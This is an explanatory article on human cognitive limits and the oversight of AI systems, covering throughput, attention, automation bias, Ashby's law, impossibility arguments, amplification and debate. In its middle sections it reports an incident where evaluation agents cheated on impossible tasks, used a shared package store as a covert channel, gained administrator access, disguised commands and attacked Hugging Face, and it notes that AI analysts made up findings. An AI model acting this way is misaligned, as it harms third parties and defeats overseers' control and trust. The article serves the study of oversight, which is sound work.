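# Human cognitive limits and the oversight of AI systems: can people keep up, and would enhancing them help?

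## What overseeing an AI system demands, and how much a person can take in

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means specifying what the system should do, watching it while it runs, judging what it produces and stepping in when something goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, because technical safeguards cannot eliminate every risk. AI systems have grown faster, larger and more numerous, but the people who oversee them read, remember and decide about as slowly as ever. Researchers disagree about how serious this mismatch is and what to do about it.

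Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Oversight matters most when people cannot be sure a system is aligned. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Agents make oversight harder because much more happens between the instruction and the result.

### The four jobs

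Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. They measure its success by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe a loop in which an overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk against some goal, decides whether to act, and then intervenes or leaves things alone. The loop assumes that someone has already set the goal. If we treat setting the goal as a separate job and combine assessing and deciding into judging, there are four jobs: specify, watch, judge and intervene.

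One of their worked examples is a hospital tool that searches CT scans of the head for acute bleeding and gives each scan a probability. Somebody has to specify how many false alarms to accept for each bleed caught in time, which takes an understanding of the medicine and enough working memory to weigh several conditions against each other. A radiologist then needs sustained attention to watch the output, case after case, when most cases are fine. To judge a suspicious result, she has to read the scan and the report, hold the relevant facts in mind and work out why they conflict, which takes reading speed, working memory and, above all, comprehension. To intervene, she has to decide quickly enough to act before the patient comes to harm.

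Besides mental resources, Gaube and colleagues consider whether the overseer has the authority to act and whether a workable intervention exists. They warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Greater cognitive ability would not help an overseer in that position.

The time available for oversight also varies widely. A radiologist who corrects a report works in real time, while a developer checking for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy can study weeks of accumulated results, and a compliance officer can take longer still. Gaube and colleagues treat these as separate layers of oversight. A cognitive limit that makes the first layer fail may barely affect the other two.

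It helps to keep four human limits apart, because they call for different remedies:

- Speed is how fast a person can take in information and turn it into choices.
- Working memory is the few items a person can hold in mind and work on at once.
- Attention over time is how long a person can stay alert to something that rarely happens.
- Comprehension is whether a person can understand the material at all, given as long as they like.

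Giving an overseer more time or more colleagues can make up for slow reading, but it doesn't help much with a proof that nobody on the team can follow.

### Working memory and chunking

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller summarised evidence that people can remember about seven items in tests of short-term memory. People took the number more literally than he intended. Nelson Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, described it as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and brought together a wide range of data supporting a smaller limit of three to five items. Cowan suggested that the limit might lie in the focus of attention, which can hold only so much, whereas other stores can keep material for a short time without attention but lose it as time passes.

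These items are "chunks", and a chunk can be large. *Which brain mechanism cannot count beyond four?* (2001), a commentary on Cowan's article, defines chunks as collections of concepts with strong associations to one another and much weaker associations to other chunks. For example, a beginner reading a few lines of code that add up a list of numbers has to keep track of the counter, the stopping condition, the running total and the list, and has no room for anything else. An experienced programmer can also hold only about four chunks, but she sees the code as a single chunk, "adds up the list", and has most of her working memory free to consider whether it is the right list.

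Expertise therefore helps a great deal in oversight, but its benefit is limited because people build chunks from patterns they have seen before. When an AI system solves a problem in an unfamiliar way, an expert may have nearly as little working memory to spare as a beginner, at least until she has studied enough of the system's solutions to form new chunks.

### Ten bits per second

The most discussed estimate of human speed comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which puts human throughput, the rate at which a person turns information into choices, at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Twenty well-chosen yes/no questions can single out one thing among 2^20, or about a million. A player of Twenty Questions who thinks of something within a few seconds has therefore made a selection worth about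 20 bits, which suggests a rate of 10 bits per second or less.

When the options are not equally likely, the measure is Shannon's entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log2 p_i

where p_i is the probability of the i-th possible action. Predictable behaviour has low entropy. There is an obvious difficulty, which is that the answer depends on how finely one measures a person's movements. Zheng and Meister deal with it by fixing a task and counting only the differences that matter to it. Which key a typist strikes matters. Whether she strikes it in 91 or 92 milliseconds does not, and they treat that variation as noise.

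The typist is their main example. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second, and a word averages about 5 characters. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so one might expect each keystroke to carry 5 or 6 bits, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. The sum is then:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Expert typists do rely on that predictability, since they type much more slowly when copying random characters. 120 words a minute is also fast. The New York Times (2024) reported an average of 51 words a minute among 168,000 volunteers, which by the same calculation is a little over 4 bits/s.

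Zheng and Meister collected figures for other activities, and these run from about 5 to 50 bits/s:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
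| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects in a half-second flash | 30–50 |

The highest figures are also the least certain. In the object study, most people could name two of the sixteen drawings they saw for half a second. If each name is a choice among a thousand common nouns, it carries about 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits/s. That figure depends on the assumed thousand nouns, and it describes a half-second burst that people could hardly keep up all day.

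*From "um" to "yeah"* (Bergey and DeDeo, 2024) provides an independent check on the figure for speech. Bergey and DeDeo used a language model to estimate how surprising each word was in a large collection of recorded English conversations, given the 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it. They found about 4 bits per word and 13 bits/s, which is close to the typist's rate and a third of the 39 in the table. The difference is mostly due to context: "protein" is a rare word, but it is easy to predict at the end of a sentence about eating more fish. The 13 bits/s is an average for casual talk, and the rate varies a lot from moment to moment, so it is not an upper limit.

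In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister anticipated the objection that people's fingers are simply slow, and answered that perception alone runs at about the same rate. The clearest example is blindfolded cube-solving, in which the player inspects the cube, covers his eyes and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying the right one takes 65 bits, and a recent record-holder did this in about 5.5 seconds. Such players spend roughly as long inspecting the cube as turning it, which would be odd if their hands were holding them back.

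The senses take in vastly more. A single cone, the type of eye cell people mostly rely on in everyday vision, can transmit about 270 bits/s, and each eye has some 6 million cones, for a total of about 1.6 billion bits/s. Rounding that to 10^9 and dividing by the typist's 10 bits/s gives a ratio of a hundred million to one, for which Zheng and Meister know of no good explanation. Some of the gap is a matter of definition, since the figure for the eye is the most the cones could transmit, while the figure for the typist includes only information relevant to her task. Still, the eye is not the bottleneck, so a larger screen with more dials does not by itself get more information into the overseer's decisions. Zheng and Meister are similarly sceptical about brain implants.

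### What the estimate leaves out

The figure of 10 bits/s is best read as an order of magnitude, and not everyone accepts that the rate is constant. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, studied tasks in which people track something with their eyes and movements. They separated the predictable part of the movement, which the brain handles with almost no effort, from the correction of surprises, and found that the rate for surprises rose with the difficulty of the task. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, measured only the mental control that selects and prioritises what reaches the conscious mind, and estimated its capacity at 3 to 4 bits/s.

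A more serious complaint is that the estimate omits most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would produce a "vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates about 465 bits/s for posture alone, based on 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, sampled 10 times a second. The calculation counts every combination of positions as a free choice when many are physically impossible, but even a tenth of the result would be several times the typist's rate.

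This is a good objection to the claim that a human being processes information at 10 bits/s, but a much weaker one to the claim that an overseer does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) attributes much of the complexity of behaviour to the body, lower-level neural control and sensory feedback, and applies the low figure only to information that changes the outcome of a task. Keeping upright in a chair may well take hundreds of bits a second, but none of them help anyone decide whether to approve a payment. Reading a log, comparing it with an instruction and choosing a response are conscious tasks, for which Sauerbrei himself called the argument "pretty airtight". Unconscious processing does help with noticing. Someone experienced at reading scans may spot an odd shape before she can say what is wrong, but she still has to turn that hunch into a verdict at the slow rate.

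The opposite mistake is to treat bits as a measure of how hard a judgement is. A decision to approve or reject carries at most one bit, but a competent reviewer may need a week to get it right. Bergey and DeDeo give the example of a teacher telling a student that he did so badly that his grade is an F. The build-up makes the letter almost certain, so it carries very little information, but many teachers would still hesitate and double-check because a mistake would be serious. Throughput limits how much work an overseer can get through, but it is a poor guide to how long she should think about a decision.

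### Reading, and doing one thing at a time

Much of what an overseer takes in is text, so reading speed is the more useful everyday figure. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, and fiction, which has shorter words, at 260. At the non-fiction rate, a 100,000-word log takes seven hours to read. Reading for forty hours a week without pausing, even to think, would cover about 570,000 words. By the same calculation used for the typist, 238 words a minute is about 20 bits/s, which is below the range for reading in Zheng and Meister's table and closer to their headline figure.

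Training does not seem to raise this limit much. *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a review of the research on speed reading, finds little evidence that anyone combines high speed with high comprehension. People can skim at 700 words a minute, but they understand less. Having the log read aloud would not help much either, since *A Lingering Question Addressed* reports that the most efficient listening rate is very similar to the silent reading rate. That suggests the limit depends more on how fast people process language than on how fast they move their eyes.

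Few overseers read a long log in full. They search, sample and skim it, so the quality of their oversight depends on whether the parts they skipped were harmless.

People also choose one response at a time. If a tone calls for one response and a light, a fraction of a second later, calls for another, the second response is delayed, as if it had to wait for the first. This delay is called the psychological refractory period. Thinking appears to be serial too, even when it involves no movement. Zheng and Meister point out that chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although examining them all in parallel would be an enormous advantage. They also note that guests at a noisy party can follow any one conversation but not all of them.

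Choices take longer when there are more options. *Artificial Stupidity* summarises Hick's law, under which the time a choice takes grows linearly with the entropy of the alternatives. In the original experiment, people responded to one lamp out of a set of two to ten, and a follow-up in 1953 put the rate at about 5 bits/s. By that measure, every doubling of the number of equally likely options adds about a fifth of a second, which is trivial for a single decision but adds up over thousands.

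A person in charge of ten agents cannot follow them all at once, so while she checks one, the other nine run without her. People are good at switching their attention, as drivers do between the road, the mirror and the speedometer. But a driver knows where to look and roughly what she will find there, while an overseer often knows neither.

### Staying alert, and trusting the machine

Speed and memory limit what even an alert person can take in, but over a long shift attention becomes the problem. People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Norman Mackworth produced the classic demonstration in 1948, in research on radar operators. His subjects spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more after the first half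 hour than during it. The task required no expertise and very little information processing, so a lack of intelligence or speed does not explain the misses.

Gaube and colleagues note that overseeing AI often means long stretches of passive monitoring, which people are poorly suited to. Improving the system can make their monitoring worse, because people have less reason to pay attention to a system that rarely fails.

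Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had only their instruments, and others also had an automated aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, participants who had it missed the event far more often than those without one. Many also followed the aid when it recommended the wrong action, even though their instruments contradicted it.

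People have reasons for this beyond laziness. If an aid is right nearly every time, checking everything it produces is mostly wasted effort, and an employer may penalise it. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. An overseer needs to rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which is possible only if she can tell the two apart. Experiments on AI work itself are needed to find out how often people manage this with present AI systems.

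### Comprehension

Telling the two apart requires comprehension, and nobody has put a figure on its limit comparable to 238 words or four chunks. The limit depends on the person, the subject and the quality of the explanation. Gaube and colleagues cite studies in which neither explaining an AI system's output nor making the system more transparent guaranteed that people understood it or intervened reliably. They expect the difficulty to grow when several AI systems interact, because their combined behavior can be hard to interpret from any one of them.

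Comprehension also differs from the other limits in how much added resources can help. More readers can cover more pages, written notes can stand in for working memory, and shorter shifts can protect attention, but it is much less clear what to add when no available person can understand why a piece of work is right or wrong. The main responses to the mismatch differ over that case. Some writers hold that people cannot keep up, and that human oversight of sufficiently fast or capable systems will exist in name only. Others would split the work into parts small enough for a person to check, or take the system itself apart into pieces a person can understand. Others propose enhancing people, so that the overseers become more intelligent along with the systems. And some would let AI systems do most of the overseeing, with people setting the aims and checking the AI overseers.

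## The view that people cannot keep up

The pessimistic view takes human limits as given and compares them with the growth of AI activity. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To oversee a piece of AI activity, a person has to understand it well enough, and soon enough, to change the outcome.
2. AI systems increasingly exceed what people can follow in speed, volume and complexity.
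3. The human capacity for oversight is nearly fixed.
4. Therefore the share of AI activity that people really oversee falls.

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day and its ten reviewers can each check 100, so people check everything. If the number of actions doubles every year while reviewing capacity grows by 10%, then after five years the reviewers can check about 1,610 actions out of 32,000, or 5%. The share falls even though the reviewers are no worse at the job and check more actions than before. These growth rates are invented, but any lasting gap between the two rates eventually has the same effect.

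A falling share doesn't necessarily increase the danger, because the other 95% of actions might be trivial, or the agents might lack permission to do anything serious. Most of the dispute is therefore about the first premise and about how much of an AI system's activity a person must understand to oversee it.

### Who holds it, and how strongly

Few writers assert all four steps without qualification. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that the pace, scale and opacity of AI systems make them formidably hard to supervise. They list five bottlenecks in human supervision, including limited attention and throughput, and the difficulty of verifying work that exceeds one's expertise. They accept the premises for unaided people, but they think research can amplify human judgement so that it stays reliable,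 and they hope to avoid the conclusion that way.

Liu and Xu (2025) go further in *Human-controllable AI*, arguing that direct supervision is impossible because autonomous systems act faster than people can react and make decisions that are often difficult to understand. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say only that speed, complexity and the number of decisions can undermine direct review, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They describe approval as largely formal when the reviewer lacks usable evidence or the time to assess it.

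The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds the strongest version of this view. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he claims that advanced AI systems will make some decisions that no human can completely understand, however good the explanation. If he is right, hiring more reviewers would not help with those decisions.

### Requisite variety

A much older piece of mathematics also seems to support the pessimists. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, published the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control in machines and living things. He considered a regulator that tries to keep some outcome steady while disturbances push it about. The variety of a thing is the number of distinguishable states it can be in, which one can measure in bits. Under Ashby's law, a regulator can reduce the variety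 of outcomes only as far as the variety of its own responses allows:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

Here H is the entropy defined in the previous section, D is the disturbance, R is the regulator's response and E is the outcome. This form of the law assumes that the regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, and that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same.

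Suppose an AI system can go wrong in 64 equally likely ways (6 bits) and its overseer has 8 possible responses (at most 3 bits). At least 3 bits of variety remain, so she cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 8. She would need 64 responses to guarantee a single acceptable outcome. The same reasoning applies to rates. If faults arrive at 50 bits per second and each needs its own correction, a person who makes choices at 10 bits per second leaves at least 40 bits per second uncorrected.

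The assumption that different disturbances lead to different outcomes is where the law loses much of its force for oversight. An off switch works in the same way whatever the agent was doing. If each response can turn up to k disturbances into the same outcome, the inequality becomes:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) − log2 k

With k = 8, the lower limit in the example is 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 bits, so eight responses may be enough for all 64 faults. Switching a system off also stops its useful work and does not undo any harm it has already done. Ashby's law is therefore a serious constraint on an overseer who wants to keep a system running and correct its faults one by one, but a much weaker one if the overseer can accept a shutdown.

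### Does Yampolskiy prove an impossibility?

Yampolskiy argues that for certain AI decisions, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible, which he calls unexplainability. He also argues that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions, which he calls incomprehensibility. He exempts simple systems in restricted domains, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and concentrates on a superintelligent system acting in new and unrestricted domains.

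One of his examples is a neural network that assesses mortgage applicants using a hundred facts about each. A list of all the facts and the network's weights would be accurate but of little use to an applicant. Naming only the two most important facts would be clear, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them. This is a problem for borderline applicants, but less so for someone whose income is so low that she would be refused whatever the other 99 facts were. "Refused because of income" would be a clear and accurate explanation for her.

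In his more general argument, Yampolskiy treats a decision, together with the data and model behind it, as a string of bits, and an explanation as a shortened form of that string. There are 2^N strings of N bits and only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten all of them without losing information. He concludes that some decisions have no explanation simpler than the whole model. The counting is correct, but it shows only that some strings can't be compressed, and leaves open whether any decision of a real network is among them. Networks learn patterns in data, and patterns make compression possible. Yampolskiy also considers an AI system that makes only decisions it can explain, and objects that these would be worse decisions, perhaps dangerously so. A developer might still accept worse decisions in order to have explainable ones.

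Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argues that if decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. But the computation behind any decision is finite, and a full record of it proves that the program produces that output from that input. There may be no proof that the decision was the best one, but in that case the AI system has no proof either. Yampolskiy grants that his mapping of decisions onto conjectures does not necessarily preserve their meaning.

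The remaining arguments concern the length and difficulty of explanations. An explanation may be too long to survey, and turning a network into an enormous tree of "if" statements makes it readable but not understandable. Yampolskiy also suggests that nobody could grasp a concept requiring an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever tested so high. But IQ ranks people against one another, so it is unclear what such a score would mean as a measure of an idea's difficulty. He compares people with simple automata that cannot recognise the languages a more powerful machine can, but concedes that people would be in the same class as the machine "given infinite time". He therefore shows that a complete explanation may be too long or too hard to follow in practice, but not that people could never understand it.

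For an overseer with an hour to decide, the two may be the same in practice. The difference still matters because notes, software and colleagues can help with length, and because people often need much less than a complete explanation. Yampolskiy's best answer to the second point is that an advanced system could tailor believable lies to its listener. If the system being overseen chooses what to leave out, the listener may not be able to tell a fair simplification from a misleading one.

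Computer science has firmer impossibility results, but they concern computation rather than people. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of certain transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem. These transformers are idealised versions of the networks behind language models. The result limits the prospect of a general procedure for certifying alignment, although many restricted systems may still be easy to verify. The limit applies to computers as well, so a faster or more intelligent overseer would not escape it.

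### Reading what 1,200 agents wrote

An incident in July 2026 provides rough numbers for the problem's scale. OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit known weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents given one looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently mostly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked.

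METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, including about 63,000 ordinary messages and 6,000 files. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

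The messages they quote vary from a few words to a few dozen, so assume an average of 20. Reading at 238 words a minute, the average for English non-fiction, one person would take:

63,000 messages × 20 words ÷ 238 words/min ≈ 5,300 minutes, or 88 hours

That is a little over two working weeks for one person, or about nine hours each for a team of ten. An average of 10 words per message would halve these figures, and 40 would double them. The messages were hard to interpret without context, so a minute each may be more realistic. The estimate for the transcripts is based on a million tokens per transcript, which is probably too low, and three-quarters of a word per token.

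| Material | One person | Each member of a team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 63,000 messages, 20 words each | 88 hours | 9 hours |
| The same messages, one minute each | 1,050 hours | 105 hours |
| 1,300 transcripts, a million tokens each | 68,000 hours | 6,800 hours |

A small team working in shifts could probably have kept up with the message board (the first row) for the whole period, if they had known it existed. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, which one person could have read in about 100 minutes. Reading the transcripts, however, would take one person about 34 years of 2,000 working hours each, or about 1,700 people a full week. OpenAI had already picked out these 1,300 transcripts by searching for signs of the message board or the attack. Someone watching live would have had tens of thousands of agents to choose from.

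The investigators had six days on site. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents' analysis alone ran to well over a thousand pages, which would take about 35 hours to read at 500 words a page. METR concluded that it had to defer substantially to the agents and could not rule out that they had lied.

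This is good evidence that people cannot read everything a large group of agents produces, but weaker evidence that people could not have overseen this group. The three investigators still reconstructed much of what happened, including who coordinated the work and why agents joined the attack. METR also reports that AI assistance made the investigation much faster, and that nothing similar would have been feasible in the time without it.

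### Constraining outcomes

The most common reply to the pessimists is that an overseer need not retrace every step. A manager doesn't follow everything her staff do, but sets goals and budgets, chooses which decisions need her approval, and looks at the results. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise hold that people need not review every action or understand every internal computation, provided that automated checks, limited permissions and independent authorisation keep an AI system's activity within limits they can assess. For example, nobody has to read an agent's reasoning to know that read-only access prevents it from altering a database directly. In Ashby's terms, limiting permissions reduces the variety of disturbances to which the overseer has to respond.

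The July incident partly supports this reply. The agents could use the message board because the package store, Artifactory, did not keep its users' activity separate. Better isolation would have closed that channel without anyone having to read the messages. But earlier agents had already left messages in the same store and gained administrator access, and on 4 July the volume of agent activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations, fixed the weakness behind the administrator access and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating through the store again. Isolation means people don't have to follow every step the agents take, but somebody still has to understand the system well enough to find the gaps in that isolation.

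Pessimists can also question the comparison with a manager. Voudouris and colleagues point out that AI agents lack the social norms and institutional structures that make delegating to people tolerably safe. An employee who finds colleagues breaking into another company may report them, even if only because they fear prosecution. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so, although many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

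Delegating to agents also has more ordinary problems. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) warns that managers who add agents to human teams may find that the agents ignore instructions or return pointless results. It also suggests that groups of agents behave more like people the more they have to cooperate, so some management experience may carry over. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh observe that giving an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue it, and that agents act so quickly that a small mistake can spread through many connected systems. A manager who looks only at results may not notice the mistake until the damage is done. Passi and Singh discuss monitoring and steering agents in real time, as well as auditing them afterward.

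For some work, people cannot judge the result either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI systems that carry out alignment research, much of which consists of tasks with no clear test of success. On such tasks, human approval does not indicate that the work is correct, and an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. The manager's method works much less well for a report whose main conclusion nobody can check than for a payment that should match an invoice.

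### Minds with tools and colleagues

Another reply accepts that overseers need to understand a good deal, but denies that one person's limits determine how much people can understand. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) respond to philosophers such as Colin McGinn, who believe that evolution has left human brains unable to solve certain scientific problems. The paper objects that this view confuses the limits of a bare brain with those of a brain that has writing, mathematics, instruments and other people to work with. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. An alien who studied people 40,000 years ago might have concluded that they would never understand curved space-time, yet people now have a theory of it, even though their biology has hardly changed.

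Boudry and colleagues also distinguish representing something accurately from grasping it intuitively. Mathematicians can calculate the number of edges and faces of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, although they may not be able to picture one. An overseer can often manage without intuitive understanding too. If a reliable program confirms every step of a proof, she can accept the theorem without seeing why it is true.

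This is a strong objection to Yampolskiy, who defines incomprehensibility by what any human could completely understand. To show that people can never understand some decision by Boudry and colleagues' standard, he would have to rule out every combination of tools and collaborators, including tools nobody has invented yet.

It does less damage to the argument about shares. Boudry and colleagues expect the limits of knowledge to feel like sinking into a swamp, with ever more effort for less progress, while their opponents imagine a wall. That slowdown is enough to support the pessimist's view, since an overseer who needs twice as long for each new system falls behind even if she can solve every problem she meets. Scientists could also take centuries over their hardest problems, and the particles they studied didn't alter the record of an experiment, whereas an AI agent can obscure what it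 did. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained places where an agent had disguised the command it ran, although these were small tests and easy to spot.

Dividing the work among more people also has drawbacks. Atreides (2023) argues in *The Human Governance Problem* that specialists become narrower as their knowledge deepens, that they lose much in communicating with each other, and that problems grow in the gaps between them. The 1,700 people needed to read the July transcripts in a week would form about 1.5 million pairs, and a plan spread over several transcripts might become visible only when the right readers compared notes. Software can do some of that comparing, but if the software is an AI system, people have to oversee it too, and they may be losing the skill to do the work themselves.

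### Holding AI to a human pace

If people's capacity to oversee AI is nearly fixed, one way to keep the share they oversee from falling is to limit how much AI systems do. Thomas Davenport, who writes about technology in business, wants people to stay involved. His *We’re Screwed If We Don’t Stay in the Agentic AI Loop* responds to a software vendor who predicted that agents would automate every business process and that a billion-dollar company might need only one human employee. Some of his earlier reasons concerned the agents' mistakes. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him on an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which the most effective agent completed only 24% of its assigned tasks. That reason weakens as agents improve, but the argument from limited human capacity does not, because better agents will be given more work.

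Liu and Xu would allow an AI system to be built only if people can control it. They would give AI full autonomy in low-risk, routine work, require human supervision at moderate risk, and leave the final decision to people where the risk is high. This allocates scarce human attention according to risk, but someone has to classify the tasks correctly, and in July a routine software test turned into an attack on another company.

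A stricter rule would allow no more agents than people can follow. At the rates assumed above, a transcript of a million tokens takes about 52 hours to read. If overseers had to read every transcript in full, each would need more than a working week to check one such agent, and there would be little point in using agents. A rule that let people rely on summaries would allow many more agents, but its value would depend on the summaries' accuracy.

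The calls of 2026 were mostly about how fast companies develop new systems, which is a different kind of pace. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem such proposals address as control lag, which they write as:

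τ_capability < τ_response

The left side is the typical time between important changes to deployed systems, and the right side is the time people need to assess a change and put adequate safeguards in place. Slower development increases the left side, which gives people time to test a system and repair something like the package store, but it doesn't shorten the transcripts once 1,200 agents are running. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a lag doesn't always end in failure, since existing restrictions may already cover the change and a company can postpone deployment until it is ready.

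Atreides starts from the same limits but recommends the opposite. He thinks human institutions outgrew human understanding long ago, and his examples are a 4,334-page United States tariff schedule and the Colorado River, from which states have allocated more water than flows through it. He thinks even a moderately sized city is too complex for people to run well, so holding AI back would leave them with problems they already cannot manage. He wants artificial general intelligence with greater cognitive capacity than people to take on that complexity. His proposal requires some way to tell whether such a system is governing well, and on the pessimistic view people are steadily losing the ability to judge that.

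## The view that the work can be divided into parts people can check

Some researchers hope to oversee AI systems in a way similar to how auditors check a large company's accounts. The auditor who signs the accounts has not seen every receipt. Her staff compare receipts with entries in the ledger, other staff add up the ledger, and she checks that the totals agree. Nobody understands every transaction, but if each part is right and the parts fit together, the accounts are right. These researchers accept that a person has to understand what she is checking, but she may only need to check a small part of the whole.

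Decomposition means dividing a task or a system into parts small enough for a person to check or understand. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a person splitting a difficult task into manageable subtasks as "factored cognition", a term it credits to the research organisation Ought. Each part has to fit within the limits described earlier, such as the four or so chunks of working memory, and correct answers to the parts must together answer the whole question. A large question may have thousands of parts, and people would be too slow to answer them all, so amplification and debate give most of that work to AI systems. Both are forms of scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided.

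### Amplification

Amplification means answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones that helpers answer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a way of training a model. In one of the paper's examples, a person has to choose between two designs for a public transit system. She might judge them poorly on her own, and it could take ten years to find out how well a design worked. She can instead ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and she can estimate construction costs by finding comparable projects and asking how this one differs.

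The training goes as follows:

1. A person receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help her answer it. A copy of the model answers the subquestion. After a few more of these, she combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
2. A second model learns to imitate her decisions, meaning which subquestions she asks and how she combines the answers.
3. The second model takes her place and, with copies of the first model as helpers, answers many more questions.
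4. The first model learns to give those answers directly, without splitting the question.
5. The improved model becomes the new helper, and the cycle repeats.

At the start the model answers at random, so the person can only answer questions she could manage alone, and the model learns to answer those. With the model's help, she can then answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns next. As this repeats, the person with the model's help stays a little ahead of the model working alone. If all goes well, the model ends up giving roughly the answers that an enormous team of copies of her would have given.

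All this assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues think this is a modest requirement, because ten copies would only need to do 10% better than one, can work one after another, and don't have the office politics of a human team. Their evidence comes from five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned these almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions where ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-written program split up the problems, and they acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

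Another problem is that the finished model answers in one go, and it may reach its answer by a completely different route from the person's. Someone using the model to compare two transit systems does not automatically get a tree of subanswers to inspect. She has to trust that the training worked, or ask for the comparison in parts.

Parts that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. Suppose one function in a program writes customers' addresses to an error log, and another sends the error log to an outside company. A reviewer could reasonably approve either function on its own. Whoever combines the reviews will notice the leak only if the summary of the first function mentions the addresses, and the reviewer who wrote it may have seen no reason to mention them.

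### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed these rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge decides which of them told her the most useful true thing.
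5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss.

Developers would run many such debates, usually with the same model on both sides, and train it to win. After training, they could stop at step 2 and take the answer.

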